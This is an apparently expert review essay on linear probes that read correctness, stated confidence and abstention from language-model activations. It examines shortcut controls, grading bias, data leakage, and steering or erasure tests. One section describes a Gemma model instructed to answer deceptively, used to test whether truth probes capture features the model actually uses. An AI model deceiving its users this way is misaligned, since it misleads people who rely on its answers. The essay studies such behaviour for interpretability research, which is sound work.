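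Suppose a model gives 100 answers at each of four stated confidences, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and is perfectly calibrated, so that 20, 40, 60 and 80 of the answers are right, respectively. If the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.5, confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But it predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.75, because many answers at 0.6 are wrong and many at 0.4 are right. The gap of +0.25 is about as large as the largest Kumaran found for labelled confidence, even though this model is perfectly calibrated.

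To test this rival account, Kumaran used the calibrated token probability as a stand-in for the truth signal. Kumaran predicted stated confidence from this probability with a linear regression, then subtracted the prediction to get a residual. According to Kumaran, if stated confidence is only a noisy version of the truth signal, the residual should be noise that predicts neither correctness nor abstention. If stated confidence also has a component for commitment, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness.

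The table gives the AUROCs for labelled confidence before and after the subtraction.

| Questions and model | Abstention, before | Correctness, before | Abstention, residual | Correctness, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen 3 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
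| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The residual has a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness, which Kumaran takes as evidence for a commitment component.

I think the test is less decisive than this, because the residual would also predict abstention under the rival account. Let stated confidence be T + N, where T is the truth signal and N is noise unrelated to correctness. In Kumaran's version of the account, the model abstains when stated confidence falls below a threshold, so the noise affects the decision as well as the rating. An unusually low N makes abstention more likely, so N predicts abstention but not correctness. The account with a commitment component D has the same form, T + D with a threshold,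 and only the name of the extra term is different.

The residual analysis rules out a model that decides from the token evidence alone and adds random noise only when it reports its confidence. It does not rule out a model that makes one fallible assessment of its answer and uses it for both the rating and the decision. If that assessment is wrongly favorable, the model will state high confidence and commit to the answer. Raising the penalty for wrong answers before the model rates itself could distinguish this from readiness to commit. The rating should fall if it reflects readiness to commit, but stay the same if it estimates correctness.

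Kumaran gives extra weight to the residuals with AUROCs below 0.5 for correctness, meaning that answers with lower residual confidence were more often right. Subtracting token probability can also produce this pattern. Suppose token probability measures evidence plus fluency, T + D, and stated confidence measures only fluency, D, where T and D are unrelated and have equal variance. The regression subtracts half the token probability, which leaves D − (T + D)/2 = (D − T)/2. This residual falls as the evidence for the answer rises, even though stated confidence contains no information about correctness.

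Gemma 4's numerical confidence on MMLU-Pro is an extreme case. It was 100 on over 98% of the valid responses, so its AUROC for correctness was 0.50. After the subtraction, the AUROC was 0.22, close to 1 minus the token probability's AUROC of 0.79. Kumaran leaves this case out of several tests because the ratings hardly vary. A milder version of the problem could still affect labelled confidence, which has only ten possible values.

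Subtracting in the other direction gives clearer evidence that token probabilities contain information about correctness that the models' stated confidence leaves out. After Kumaran removed the part of the token probability that stated confidence could predict, the rest still predicted correctness with a median AUROC of 0.69.

### Probes for correctness and commitment

Kumaran also trained two probes on Gemma 4's activations just after its answer, before the request to commit or abstain appeared. One predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, and the other predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. At the last token of the question, the scores were only 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appears after the model has an answer to assess.

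The decision probe has a built-in advantage over a correctness probe. The model made its decisions without random sampling, so its computation fully determines them, but correctness also depends on facts the model may never have learned. This kind of difference between the probes would appear even if the model used all its knowledge to judge its answers.

The cosine between the two probes' weights was −0.01 in Gemma 4 and −0.025 in Gemma 3. These values are open to the same objections as Miao and Ungar's. A probe with thousands of weights, trained on about 2,000 answers and with an AUROC of 0.66, gives a noisy direction that would be nearly perpendicular to most others. Gemma 4 also abstained on 16.9% of its wrong answers and 14.1% of its right ones, so its decisions to abstain had little to do with correctness to begin with.

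Differences of means again gave larger cosines between the directions for labelled confidence and token probability: 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers of Gemma 4, and about 0.80 in Gemma 3. In Gemma 4, Kumaran took the part of the stated-confidence direction perpendicular to the token-probability direction and steered with it while the model made its decision. Steering towards low confidence increased abstention, and steering towards high confidence reduced it slightly. This is better evidence than the cosines that the direction affects whether the model commits to an answer, although a fallible estimate of correctness would have the same effect. Kumaran did not try this in Gemma 3, where the two directions were too similar to separate cleanly.

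### Where stated confidence comes from

A model might compute its stated confidence only when asked for it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. The prompt contains, in order, the question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and the word "Confidence" with a colon. The model processes text from left to right, so its activation at the line break can't depend on the instructions that follow.

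Steering at the line break nevertheless changed the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at later layers, 30 to 35. Copying the activation at the line break from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one also lowered the stated confidence, even though the question and answer stayed the same.

They then blocked attention between particular tokens to trace how information reaches the rating. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer had no more effect than a control. With a shorter prompt, blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, and did so in earlier layers. The model therefore seems to assess the answer at the line break, store the result there, and retrieve it when it gives a rating.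 However, the prompt opens by announcing an answer the model gave earlier, which might hint that an evaluation is coming, so the experiment doesn't fully establish that models assess their answers when no one will ask for a rating.

Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained another 38%. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, not only how fluently it produced the answer. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes stated confidence, in the models and task it studies, as only a yes-or-no check on whether the output looks plausible, while probes could detect that the model was working from corrupted input.

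When models are asked for their confidence also affects how we compare the studies. Miao and Ungar asked models how likely they were to solve a problem they had not attempted. In both Kumaran papers, the question was about an answer the model had already given. "Stated confidence" can therefore mean a prediction or an assessment of an existing answer, and a direction for one may not work for the other.

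Probes can also read stated confidence at token positions that don't influence it. At the token just after the line break, a probe could predict the confidence rating, but steering there did not change the rating.

### A frozen probe in a longer conversation

The reading for the chance of being right may also change its meaning as a conversation goes on. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then kept the probe's weights fixed while a user replied. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 200 trivia questions. The user then asked again, agreed, supplied the correct answer, or insisted on a wrong one.

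The probe's score rose by 0.64 when the model switched to the correct answer, but it also rose by 0.38 on 81 answers that were wrong and stayed wrong after the user simply asked again. If the probe measured correctness throughout, its score should rise only when a wrong answer became right. Tran concludes that the score follows the answer the model keeps, whether or not it is true.

The next table shows how well four measures ranked right answers above wrong ones, before and after the user insisted on a wrong answer. P(True) is again the probability the model gives to its answer being true.

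| Measure | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Likelihood of the answer's tokens | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Stated confidence went from the worst measure to the second best, although it was still badly calibrated. Whether a probe does better than stated confidence can therefore depend on when in the conversation one compares them.

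Tran's explanation is less certain than the drop in AUROC. The main analysis scored the same questions the probe was trained on, where wrong answers start close to 0 and have almost no room to fall. When probes were tested only on new questions, the scores of wrong answers still rose after a repeated question by 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 in Llama-3-8B, but in four other models the change was negative or too small to distinguish from zero. Even on new questions, wrong answers start with below-average scores, so some of the rise could be regression to the mean. Tran's control with shuffled labels doesn't account for this effect, because wrong answers don't start low when the labels are random. The study also didn't steer the models, so it doesn't show whether the quantity the probe reads contributes to the model keeping its answer.

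### Testing whether two readings are separate

A better test than the cosine asks whether each reading predicts its own target after we account for the other. Let a be a probe's reading of the chance of being right and s a probe's reading of stated confidence. On one set of questions, fit

accuracy = k₁ + b₁a + c₁s

stated confidence = k₂ + b₂a + c₂s

The next step is to apply these equations, without refitting them, to new questions, preferably from another dataset. Together, *a* and *s* should predict accuracy better than *s* alone, and stated confidence better than *a* alone. Testing on new questions matters because an extra reading nearly always improves the fit to the original data.

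Miao and Ungar's removal experiment comes fairly close to this. Each reading survived the removal of the other's directions on questions the probes had not seen, though not on a different dataset. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) applies the idea to a probe for whether a model will endorse its own answer. The probe's direction had a cosine of 0.007 with a direction for how reliably the model retrieves the answer, with reliability estimated from 20 samples. A more useful test in the paper used that reliability, stated confidence, token probabilities and the model's own yes-or-no check to predict whether the model's second answer would be correct. Adding the probe raised the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.934, so it added some information, but the other measures already provided most of what it could contribute to this prediction.

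Passing the test doesn't prove that two readings measure different things. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show that such claims are often false when the measures are noisy, and that large samples make the problem worse. Suppose two readings each equal the same quantity x plus independent noise with the same variance as x. One reading alone explains 50% of the variation in x. Both together explain 67%, because averaging them cancels some of the noise. Each reading adds 17 percentage points to what the other explains, on new data as well as old, even though both measure x.

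A crossover is harder to explain this way. If two readings differ only in how noisy they are, the less noisy one should predict both targets better. Each reading should win on its own target only if it contains something that the other lacks. Kumaran's figures for labelled confidence and token probability on SimpleQA include one case of each kind:

| Model | Measure | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for abstention |
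|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 | Token probability | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | Token probability | 0.74 | 0.84 |

In Gemma 4, each measure is better than the other at predicting one of the two outcomes, which is good evidence that they are separate. In GPT-4o, the token probability is better at predicting both outcomes, so labelled confidence could be a noisier version of the same signal.

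## Ruling out shortcuts and unreliable labels

A probe can score well by detecting something that is only correlated with its label. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of questions about famous people and 20% of questions about obscure ones, and the two kinds are equally common. A probe that detects only fame would predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.8, without detecting whether the model knows any particular fact.

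Cheang and colleagues grouped the subjects of their questions by fame, measured by Wikipedia page views. Llama 3 recalled the right answer for 5% of the least viewed subjects and 52% of the most viewed.

Topic and question type are shortcuts too. A model may be good at science and bad at history, and it can get half of all yes-no questions right by guessing. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. Its input was the output of a tiny sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, not Llama's activations, yet its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. A probe that reads the activations after the model has answered can also use the answer's length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple measures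 of length often detected wrong answers as well as semantic entropy did.

Reporting several quantities makes shortcuts harder to notice. When a question is about an obscure person, a model is less likely to answer correctly, and it probably gives more varied answers and declines more often. Probes for correctness, uncertainty and abstention could therefore all be detecting how famous the person is, and their agreement would look like evidence that they work.

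Each output needs its own controls, because two probes can both rely on shortcuts even when their readings disagree. Suppose a correctness probe tracks a question's topic and an uncertainty probe tracks its length. Each might predict its own target better than the other does, and the pair would then pass the crossover test for separate readings even though neither measures anything about the model's knowledge.

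### Labels that depend on the wording of the answer

A probe can also learn the biases of the method used to grade its training answers. Many studies count an answer as right if it shares enough words with a reference answer. One common measure, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both. If the reference is one word long, a correct answer written as a full sentence can fail, so an answer's length predicts its label partly because length affects the grading.

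*The Illusion of Progress* compared ROUGE-L labels with GPT-4o mini's judgments. One detector it tested was perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds its own answer. On one set of Mistral's answers, perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.85 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.58 with GPT-4o mini's. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score; relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. On Llama's answers to trivia questions, perplexity's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.79, so bad labels can also make a detector look worse than it is.

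Language models need careful instructions to be good graders. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had a person check 900 answers for factual errors and compared the results with automatic grades. When they asked GPT-5.4 whether the reference supported everything in an answer, it wrongly flagged 110 of 300 answers from Llama and missed one bad answer. Most short references don't mention every true detail that a model might add. When they asked about contradictions and false claims instead, it wrongly flagged 20 answers and missed 13 bad ones. GPT-5.4's agreement with the person, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), rose from 0.31 to 0.78. Two people grading independently reached 0.81.

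Incomplete references can also create a topic shortcut. Seo and colleagues describe a dataset that lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so "mathematics" counts as an error. If such gaps are more common in some topics than others, a probe can predict these "errors" from the topic. Srey and colleagues also got worse probes with word-overlap grading, so it makes sense to check a sample of labels by hand before running any other control.

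### Splitting the data and shuffling the labels

The easiest control is to keep related examples together when dividing the data. Suppose a dataset has ten answers to each question, and each answer goes into the training set with a probability of 0.75. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) calculates that a question then has answers in both the training and test sets with a probability of 1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.94. The probe can do well on the test by recognising questions it has already seen.

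If a probe relies on a shortcut, its score falls when related examples are kept on the same side of the train-test split. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) used a dataset with several questions about each scientist. A small neural network that detected Llama's false answers had an AUROC of 0.90 with a random split, but 0.77 when all questions about a scientist were kept on the same side.

Leakage between the training and test sets can also lower a probe's score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, a probe at one layer tended to give each test example its partner's label and was right only 24% of the time. Keeping the pairs together raised this to 56%. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, by contrast, the two kinds of split gave AUROCs within 0.003 of each other, so that probe passed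 this check.

The next control is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels. Its AUROC should fall to about 0.5, and a clearly higher score suggests a leak or an advantage from picking the best of many layers. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness*, the average over all layers was 0.49 with shuffled labels, although the best layer reached 0.62 in one case. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77. This control can't establish the paper's conclusion that its probe reads correctness and not "spurious structure", because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and features such as topic and fame. A probe that detected only fame would also fall to about 0.5.

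### Control tasks

Control tasks keep some of the structure that shuffling destroys. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced them for probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Since the tags mean nothing, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

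| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network's accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations because the network can learn nearly any set of tags.

To check whether a truth probe has memorised cities, a researcher could train a control probe on random labels, giving every statement about a city the same label. If the control probe scores close to the real one, the real probe may have memorised cities. When each city appears in only the training set or only the test set, any control probe should score about 0.5, so the control then mainly checks that no city appears in both sets.

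Shuffled-label controls can also test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would help a model solve a task when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain helped more often, so a probe could have scored well by reading position alone. The control shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another. Similarly, shuffling labels within each topic, such as geography or history, would show how much a correctness probe can gain from topic.

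### Comparing the probe with the text

Researchers can only shuffle within categories they have thought of, so a text-only classifier is a broader control. It gets the same questions, labels and split as the probe, but no activations. It often uses TF-IDF features, which count the words in each question and give more weight to words that few questions contain. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the activations contain anything beyond the wording.

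Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with the best of four text-based classifiers, some of which also received the topic or expected difficulty. On 784 questions, the probe for whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly beat the best classifier by only 2.4 percentage points, while the probe for whether it would refuse rather than answer wrongly did so by 7.4 points. The questions contained a shortcut for predicting refusals, because all 147 refusals concerned events after the model's training cutoff and nearly all questions about such events name a year. On these questions alone, the refusal probe still led by 9.6 points.

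Small leads are somewhat suspect because Kazei picked the best of 29 layers, but some leads are large. On PopQA, the correctness probe led by 4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and by 25 for Llama 3.2 3B, so the same questions can produce a much stronger probe in one model than in another.

Seo and colleagues tried to remove a shortcut from a dataset called ParaRel by using different topics for training and testing. The text classifier's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58, and the probe's fell from 0.89 to 0.70. Topic probably accounted for much of the probe's original score, although transferring to new topics is also harder. The probe's lead over the text classifier grew from 0.06 to 0.13, which suggests that the probe detected something beyond the wording.

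A probe on the token embedding, the vector a token has before any layer processes it, tests the experimental setup. If every prompt ends in the same token, this probe must score exactly 0.5, as in Vicidomini's check. A higher score means that the last token varies or the researcher recorded the wrong activations.

### A pre-registered test of 30 combinations

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) combined several of these controls. They pre-registered their hypotheses and pass rules, then tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six sets of 500 questions, giving 30 combinations, or cells. Three sets test factual recall (PopQA questions about popular subjects, PopQA questions about unpopular subjects, and SimpleQA), and three test mathematical reasoning.

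For each question, they sampled ten answers and computed the semantic entropy. Questions above the median for their cell got the label "inconsistent". The probes therefore measure uncertainty, not correctness, and they read the last token of the prompt, before the model has answered. To pass, a cell had to meet these conditions:

- At some depth in the model, the probe has an AUROC of at least 0.65.
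- It beats 20 probes trained on shuffled labels.
- It beats a TF-IDF classifier that sees only the prompt.
- A probe on the token embedding scores between 0.40 and 0.60.

One cell failed the last check with a score of 0.634. The researchers also had a person check 200 of the automatic correctness grades, and 195 were right.

Their main question was how deep in the model the probes begin to work. In the pre-registered test, which used five depths, the probes seemed to work earlier for recall than for reasoning, but a stricter version gave a borderline p-value of 0.052. After seeing these results, they designed a follow-up with 21 depths, in which 24 cells passed. On average, the probes reached 0.65 after 7% of the layers for recall and 28% for reasoning.

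This could suggest that a model can tell almost immediately whether it will recall a fact consistently. But in 9 of the 11 recall cells that passed, the word-count classifier matched or beat the early probe. The results for the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model are typical:

| Questions | Word counts | Early probe | Probe at best depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, popular subjects | 0.838 | 0.796 | 0.879 |
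| PopQA, unpopular subjects | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.863 |
| SimpleQA | 0.802 | 0.729 | 0.853 |

Probes on early layers may detect only the wording. Later layers probably add something, since the probe at the best depth scored higher than the word-count baseline in all 11 recall cells, by 0.04 to 0.13. The smaller leads are unreliable because each score is based on about 100 questions and the best depth was chosen from 21.

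An earlier version of the code had a serious bug. The part that records activations stayed on while the model wrote its answer, so it also captured output tokens. A probe trained on that data could have seemed to predict the model's uncertainty in advance when the probe was in fact reading the answer. The researchers fixed the bug and added an automatic test for it. The embedding check helps catch this kind of mistake because output tokens differ between questions, so their embeddings can predict the label.

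### Stated confidence in three formats

Ghosh and colleagues measured how much stated confidence depends on how one asks for it, using three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and a pass scored 0. They had required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats.

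| Formats | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.07 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.25 |

The model gave a confidence of 90 or higher in 87% of replies, but still passed in 27% of those cases. With these penalties, passing makes sense only when the chance of being right is below two-thirds, so these passes contradict the model's stated confidence.

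Part of the disagreement comes from the scales. Ranks carry little information when nearly all the numbers are above 90, and the choice to pass has only two values and also depends on how the model treats risk. But even the number and the label, which are two ways of reporting the same thing, barely agree, so a probe trained on one format may fail on another. A low calibration error would not reveal this, because Ghosh and colleagues count calibration error as only one component of the forecast error.

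The same data shows how a confound can make two readings agree. Across all cells, the raw stated confidence and the probe's score had a correlation of 0.09. After the researchers calibrated both scores separately in each cell, the correlation rose to 0.83. They attribute most of the increase to differences in difficulty between cells. Calibration moves both scores towards the cell's average, so both end up high in easy cells and low in hard ones, even if they are unrelated within each cell.

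### Reading another model's activations

The last control trains a probe on a different model that reads the same text. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, report this control on a logic task. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. They tested the probes on logical structures absent from the training data.

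| What the score uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose text encoder | 0.642 |
| Word overlap between premises and conclusion | 0.759 |
| Qwen's activations, with the premises removed | 0.817 |
| Qwen's own preference for "yes" over "no" | 0.887 |
| Qwen's activations | 0.964 |
| Activations of another model, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.990 |

The probe easily beat the word-overlap baseline, but this isn't enough to show that it reads a logical judgment. A probe scored 0.817 even without the premises, which are needed to tell whether a conclusion follows. Presumably it detected which conclusions sounded plausible. Better evidence comes from invalid conclusions that only swap who does what, as in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". On these, the score was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

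Much of the information was also available without a probe. Qwen always scored "yes" above "no", but by a wider margin for valid conclusions, and moving the cut-off raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions themselves, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, outperformed the probes. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the features had an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for the probe. A text-only control for a probe that reads answers should therefore include the answer as well as the question.

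The 0.990 from Phi is harder to interpret. The paper describes a probe trained on "Qwen3-0.6B structures" and applied to Phi's activations. The same probe weights can't fit both models, because Qwen's activations have 1,024 entries and Phi's have 3,072. The researchers probably trained a new probe on Phi's activations with the same examples and labels.

In that case, the result shows that validity is easy to read from the activations of a model that is good at the task (Phi answered 92% of the questions correctly). The Qwen probe may still be reading Qwen's own processing, since both models could represent whether an argument is valid. But a high probe score on Qwen isn't evidence of knowledge that only Qwen has.

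Correctness, uncertainty and knowledge confidence differ between models. If Phi's activations predicted Qwen's mistakes as well as Qwen's own activations did, the probe might be reading how hard the questions are for models in general. A similar result would not be a problem for a truth probe, which should work on any model that knows the facts.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict the correctness of its answers better than another model's activations do, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the full test sets, another model's activations usually worked about as well. However, the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe could predict whether one model would answer correctly by detecting whether the other would.

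They then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. For factual questions, a model's own activations now did better than the other model's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. In a version of the test that also allowed probes on a larger model, the lead was small, about 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC averaged over layers. It appeared after the early layers and grew with depth, as expected if it came from retrieving stored facts.

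This is good evidence that the activations contain some information specific to the model. It is less useful for estimating how much a model's own activations help in ordinary use, because the test puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If that probe has learned to use the other model's knowledge as a stand-in for this model's, it will make errors on the questions where the two models differ.

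On mathematics, the model's own activations predicted mistakes no better than another model's did, even on these questions. A probe that predicts mathematical mistakes may therefore mainly detect how hard the problem is, which another model's activations also encode.

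## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can pass every control for shortcuts and still read information the model doesn't use. Each layer passes on its whole activation, but much of it may have no effect on later layers.

Suppose an activation has two entries that are both 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The model answers "true" whenever the first entry is positive and ignores the second. A probe that reads only the second entry classifies every statement correctly, although the model would give the same answers without that entry. More test data can't reveal this, because the two entries always agree. Researchers have to change the second entry and see whether the model's output changes.

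### Steering, erasure and interchange

There are three common ways to change an activation h along a direction w of length 1:

- Steering adds a multiple of the direction: h′ = h + αw.
- Erasure removes the part of the activation that lies along it: h′ = h − (w·h)w.
- Interchange replaces that part with the matching part of another input's activation h₂: h′ = h − (w·h)w + (w·h₂)w.

In the example, a true statement has the activation (1, 1), and the probe's direction is (0, 1). Steering with α = −2 gives (1, −1), erasure gives (1, 0), and interchange with a false statement gives (1, −1). The probe's output changes sign or becomes zero each time, but the model still outputs "true". These experiments therefore have to measure the model's output as well as the probe's.

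A successful experiment doesn't show that the model uses everything the probe reads, either. In the example, the difference of means points along (1, 1), which gives equal weight to the entry the model uses and the one it ignores. Steering along it would still flip the answer, because it changes the entry the model uses.

| Intervention | What a change in the model's output shows | What it leaves open |
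|---|---|---|
| Steering | The direction can influence the output | Whether the model normally uses it, since a large push can create activations that never occur in practice |
| Erasure | The model needed something in that direction | Whether it needed truth or another feature that shares the direction |
| Interchange | The swapped part is enough to change the output for these inputs | Whether that part carries truth or something else that differs between the inputs |

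A null result is also hard to interpret. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe separated true from false perfectly, but small pushes along its direction had no consistent effect on the answers. The model had answered none of these cases truthfully before steering, so the experiment could only detect an increase in truthful answers. The pushes were at most 8.6% of the length of a typical activation. Steering can also fail at one token and work at a neighbouring one, as it did when Kumaran and colleagues steered stated confidence. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a layer may hold information that still needs a nonlinear transformation, and steering is unlikely to work there.

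*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that erasing the direction that carries a correctness signal lowered a model's accuracy on medical questions by 3.6 percentage points, and that the loss was specific to that direction. Adding a fixed vector did not correct the model's mistakes. I think these results are compatible, because the vector is the same for every question and so can't supply the particular fact that the model is missing.

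### Features that the probe reads and the model ignores

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of entry in a real model. They trained Bürger and colleagues' TTPD probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly a small change in each one affected the model's preference for "True" over "False".

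The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, where chance would give fewer than one. Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing random features flipped 1%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, although these had the largest effect on the probe's score.

The shared features were bound to do well, because the researchers selected them partly for their influence on the output. The comparison between probe-only and random features is more informative, because it suggests that the model makes some use of the probe-only features too. When the researchers chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the probe-only features flipped 8.5% of answers, not far below the 12.2% for shared features.

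Across 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 of the model's answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", so the features influence its answers. But removing them did not make the model honest. Its accuracy was 40% because it had been instructed to deceive, and that figure did not rise.

One remedy is to prevent a probe from using directions that barely affect later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes for various concepts to the directions with the most downstream influence. Median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the probes worked much better for steering the models. Ordinary probes apparently gain a little accuracy from information that the models hardly use.

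### The steering test for sAwMIL

A crude intervention can change a model's output simply by disturbing the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad designed a test that subtracts such general effects. They cut each statement just before the claim is complete ("The city of Riga is in") and steered the activation at the last remaining token, once by adding the truth direction and once by subtracting it. Each time, they measured the log probabilities of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random sequence with the same number of tokens.

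Here are some invented changes in log probability, relative to the model without steering:

| Continuation | Direction added | Direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| Random | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Switching from subtracting the direction to adding it raises the correct ending by 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1 and the random one by 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3. The difference, 0.8, is the interaction term, which measures how much more the direction affects the correct ending. If steering had made every ending more likely by the same amount, the interaction would be zero.

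The researchers tested 16 models on three datasets. For each of the 48 combinations, they took the five layers where the probe classified best and used the one with the median interaction, to avoid picking the layer with the most favorable result. They then divided the interaction by the leftover variation in the data, took the absolute value, and pooled the results. The table gives the results for the stronger of two doses, which was three standard deviations of each probe's scores.

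| Direction | Pooled effect | 95% interval | Significant combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL (is-true) | 0.439 | 0.357 to 0.520 | 41 of 48 |
| TTPD | 0.411 | 0.332 to 0.491 | 40 of 48 |
| Last-token support vector machine (is-true) | 0.334 | 0.267 to 0.402 | 34 of 48 |
| Difference of means | 0.155 | 0.116 to 0.193 | 24 of 48 |

sAwMIL's lead over TTPD is well within the margin of error. But TTPD transferred poorly between datasets, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that its direction influences the models but is noisy. The two findings are easy to reconcile, because the steering test ran separately on each dataset and so didn't require a direction to transfer. The transfer test also included statements about invented things, which TTPD had never trained on, so its low score there doesn't only reflect a bad truth direction.

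The weak result for the difference of means is more surprising, since that method steered much better than logistic regression in Marks and Tegmark's experiment. That experiment steered completed statements, whereas this one steers before the claim is complete. The doses may also matter, because each one depends on the probe's own scores, so two probes at the same nominal dose may not move an activation equally far.

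The interaction term is less specific to truth than it seems. A direction that made all country names more likely after "The city of Riga is in" would favour "Latvia" over random tokens and pass the test. "Estonia" would be a stricter control. Because the pooled effect ignores the sign, a direction that made correct endings less likely when added would also count as a success. The test does show that these directions do more than disrupt the model in general.

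### Three interventions on correctness

Cho and colleagues applied all three interventions to the correctness direction. They steered Qwen2-7B by adding the direction at every token while it answered 617 questions about common misconceptions. Its hallucination rate (the share of wrong answers) fell by 9.1 points, from about 61% at the most negative setting to about 52% at the most positive. Adding a random direction, or one perpendicular to the probe's, changed the rate by less than a point.

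The error rate shifted by between 2.8 and 10.0 points across six models. With 617 questions, the difference between two error rates has a standard error of about 2.8 points if we treat the runs as independent, so only three of the six effects are clearly larger than noise on their own. All six had the expected sign, which is better evidence than any one of them. In Gemma 2 2B, the perpendicular control moved the rate by 4.5 points in the opposite direction, more than the learned direction moved it. A single random vector is therefore a weak control, and testing dozens would better show how much steering in random directions changes the error rate.

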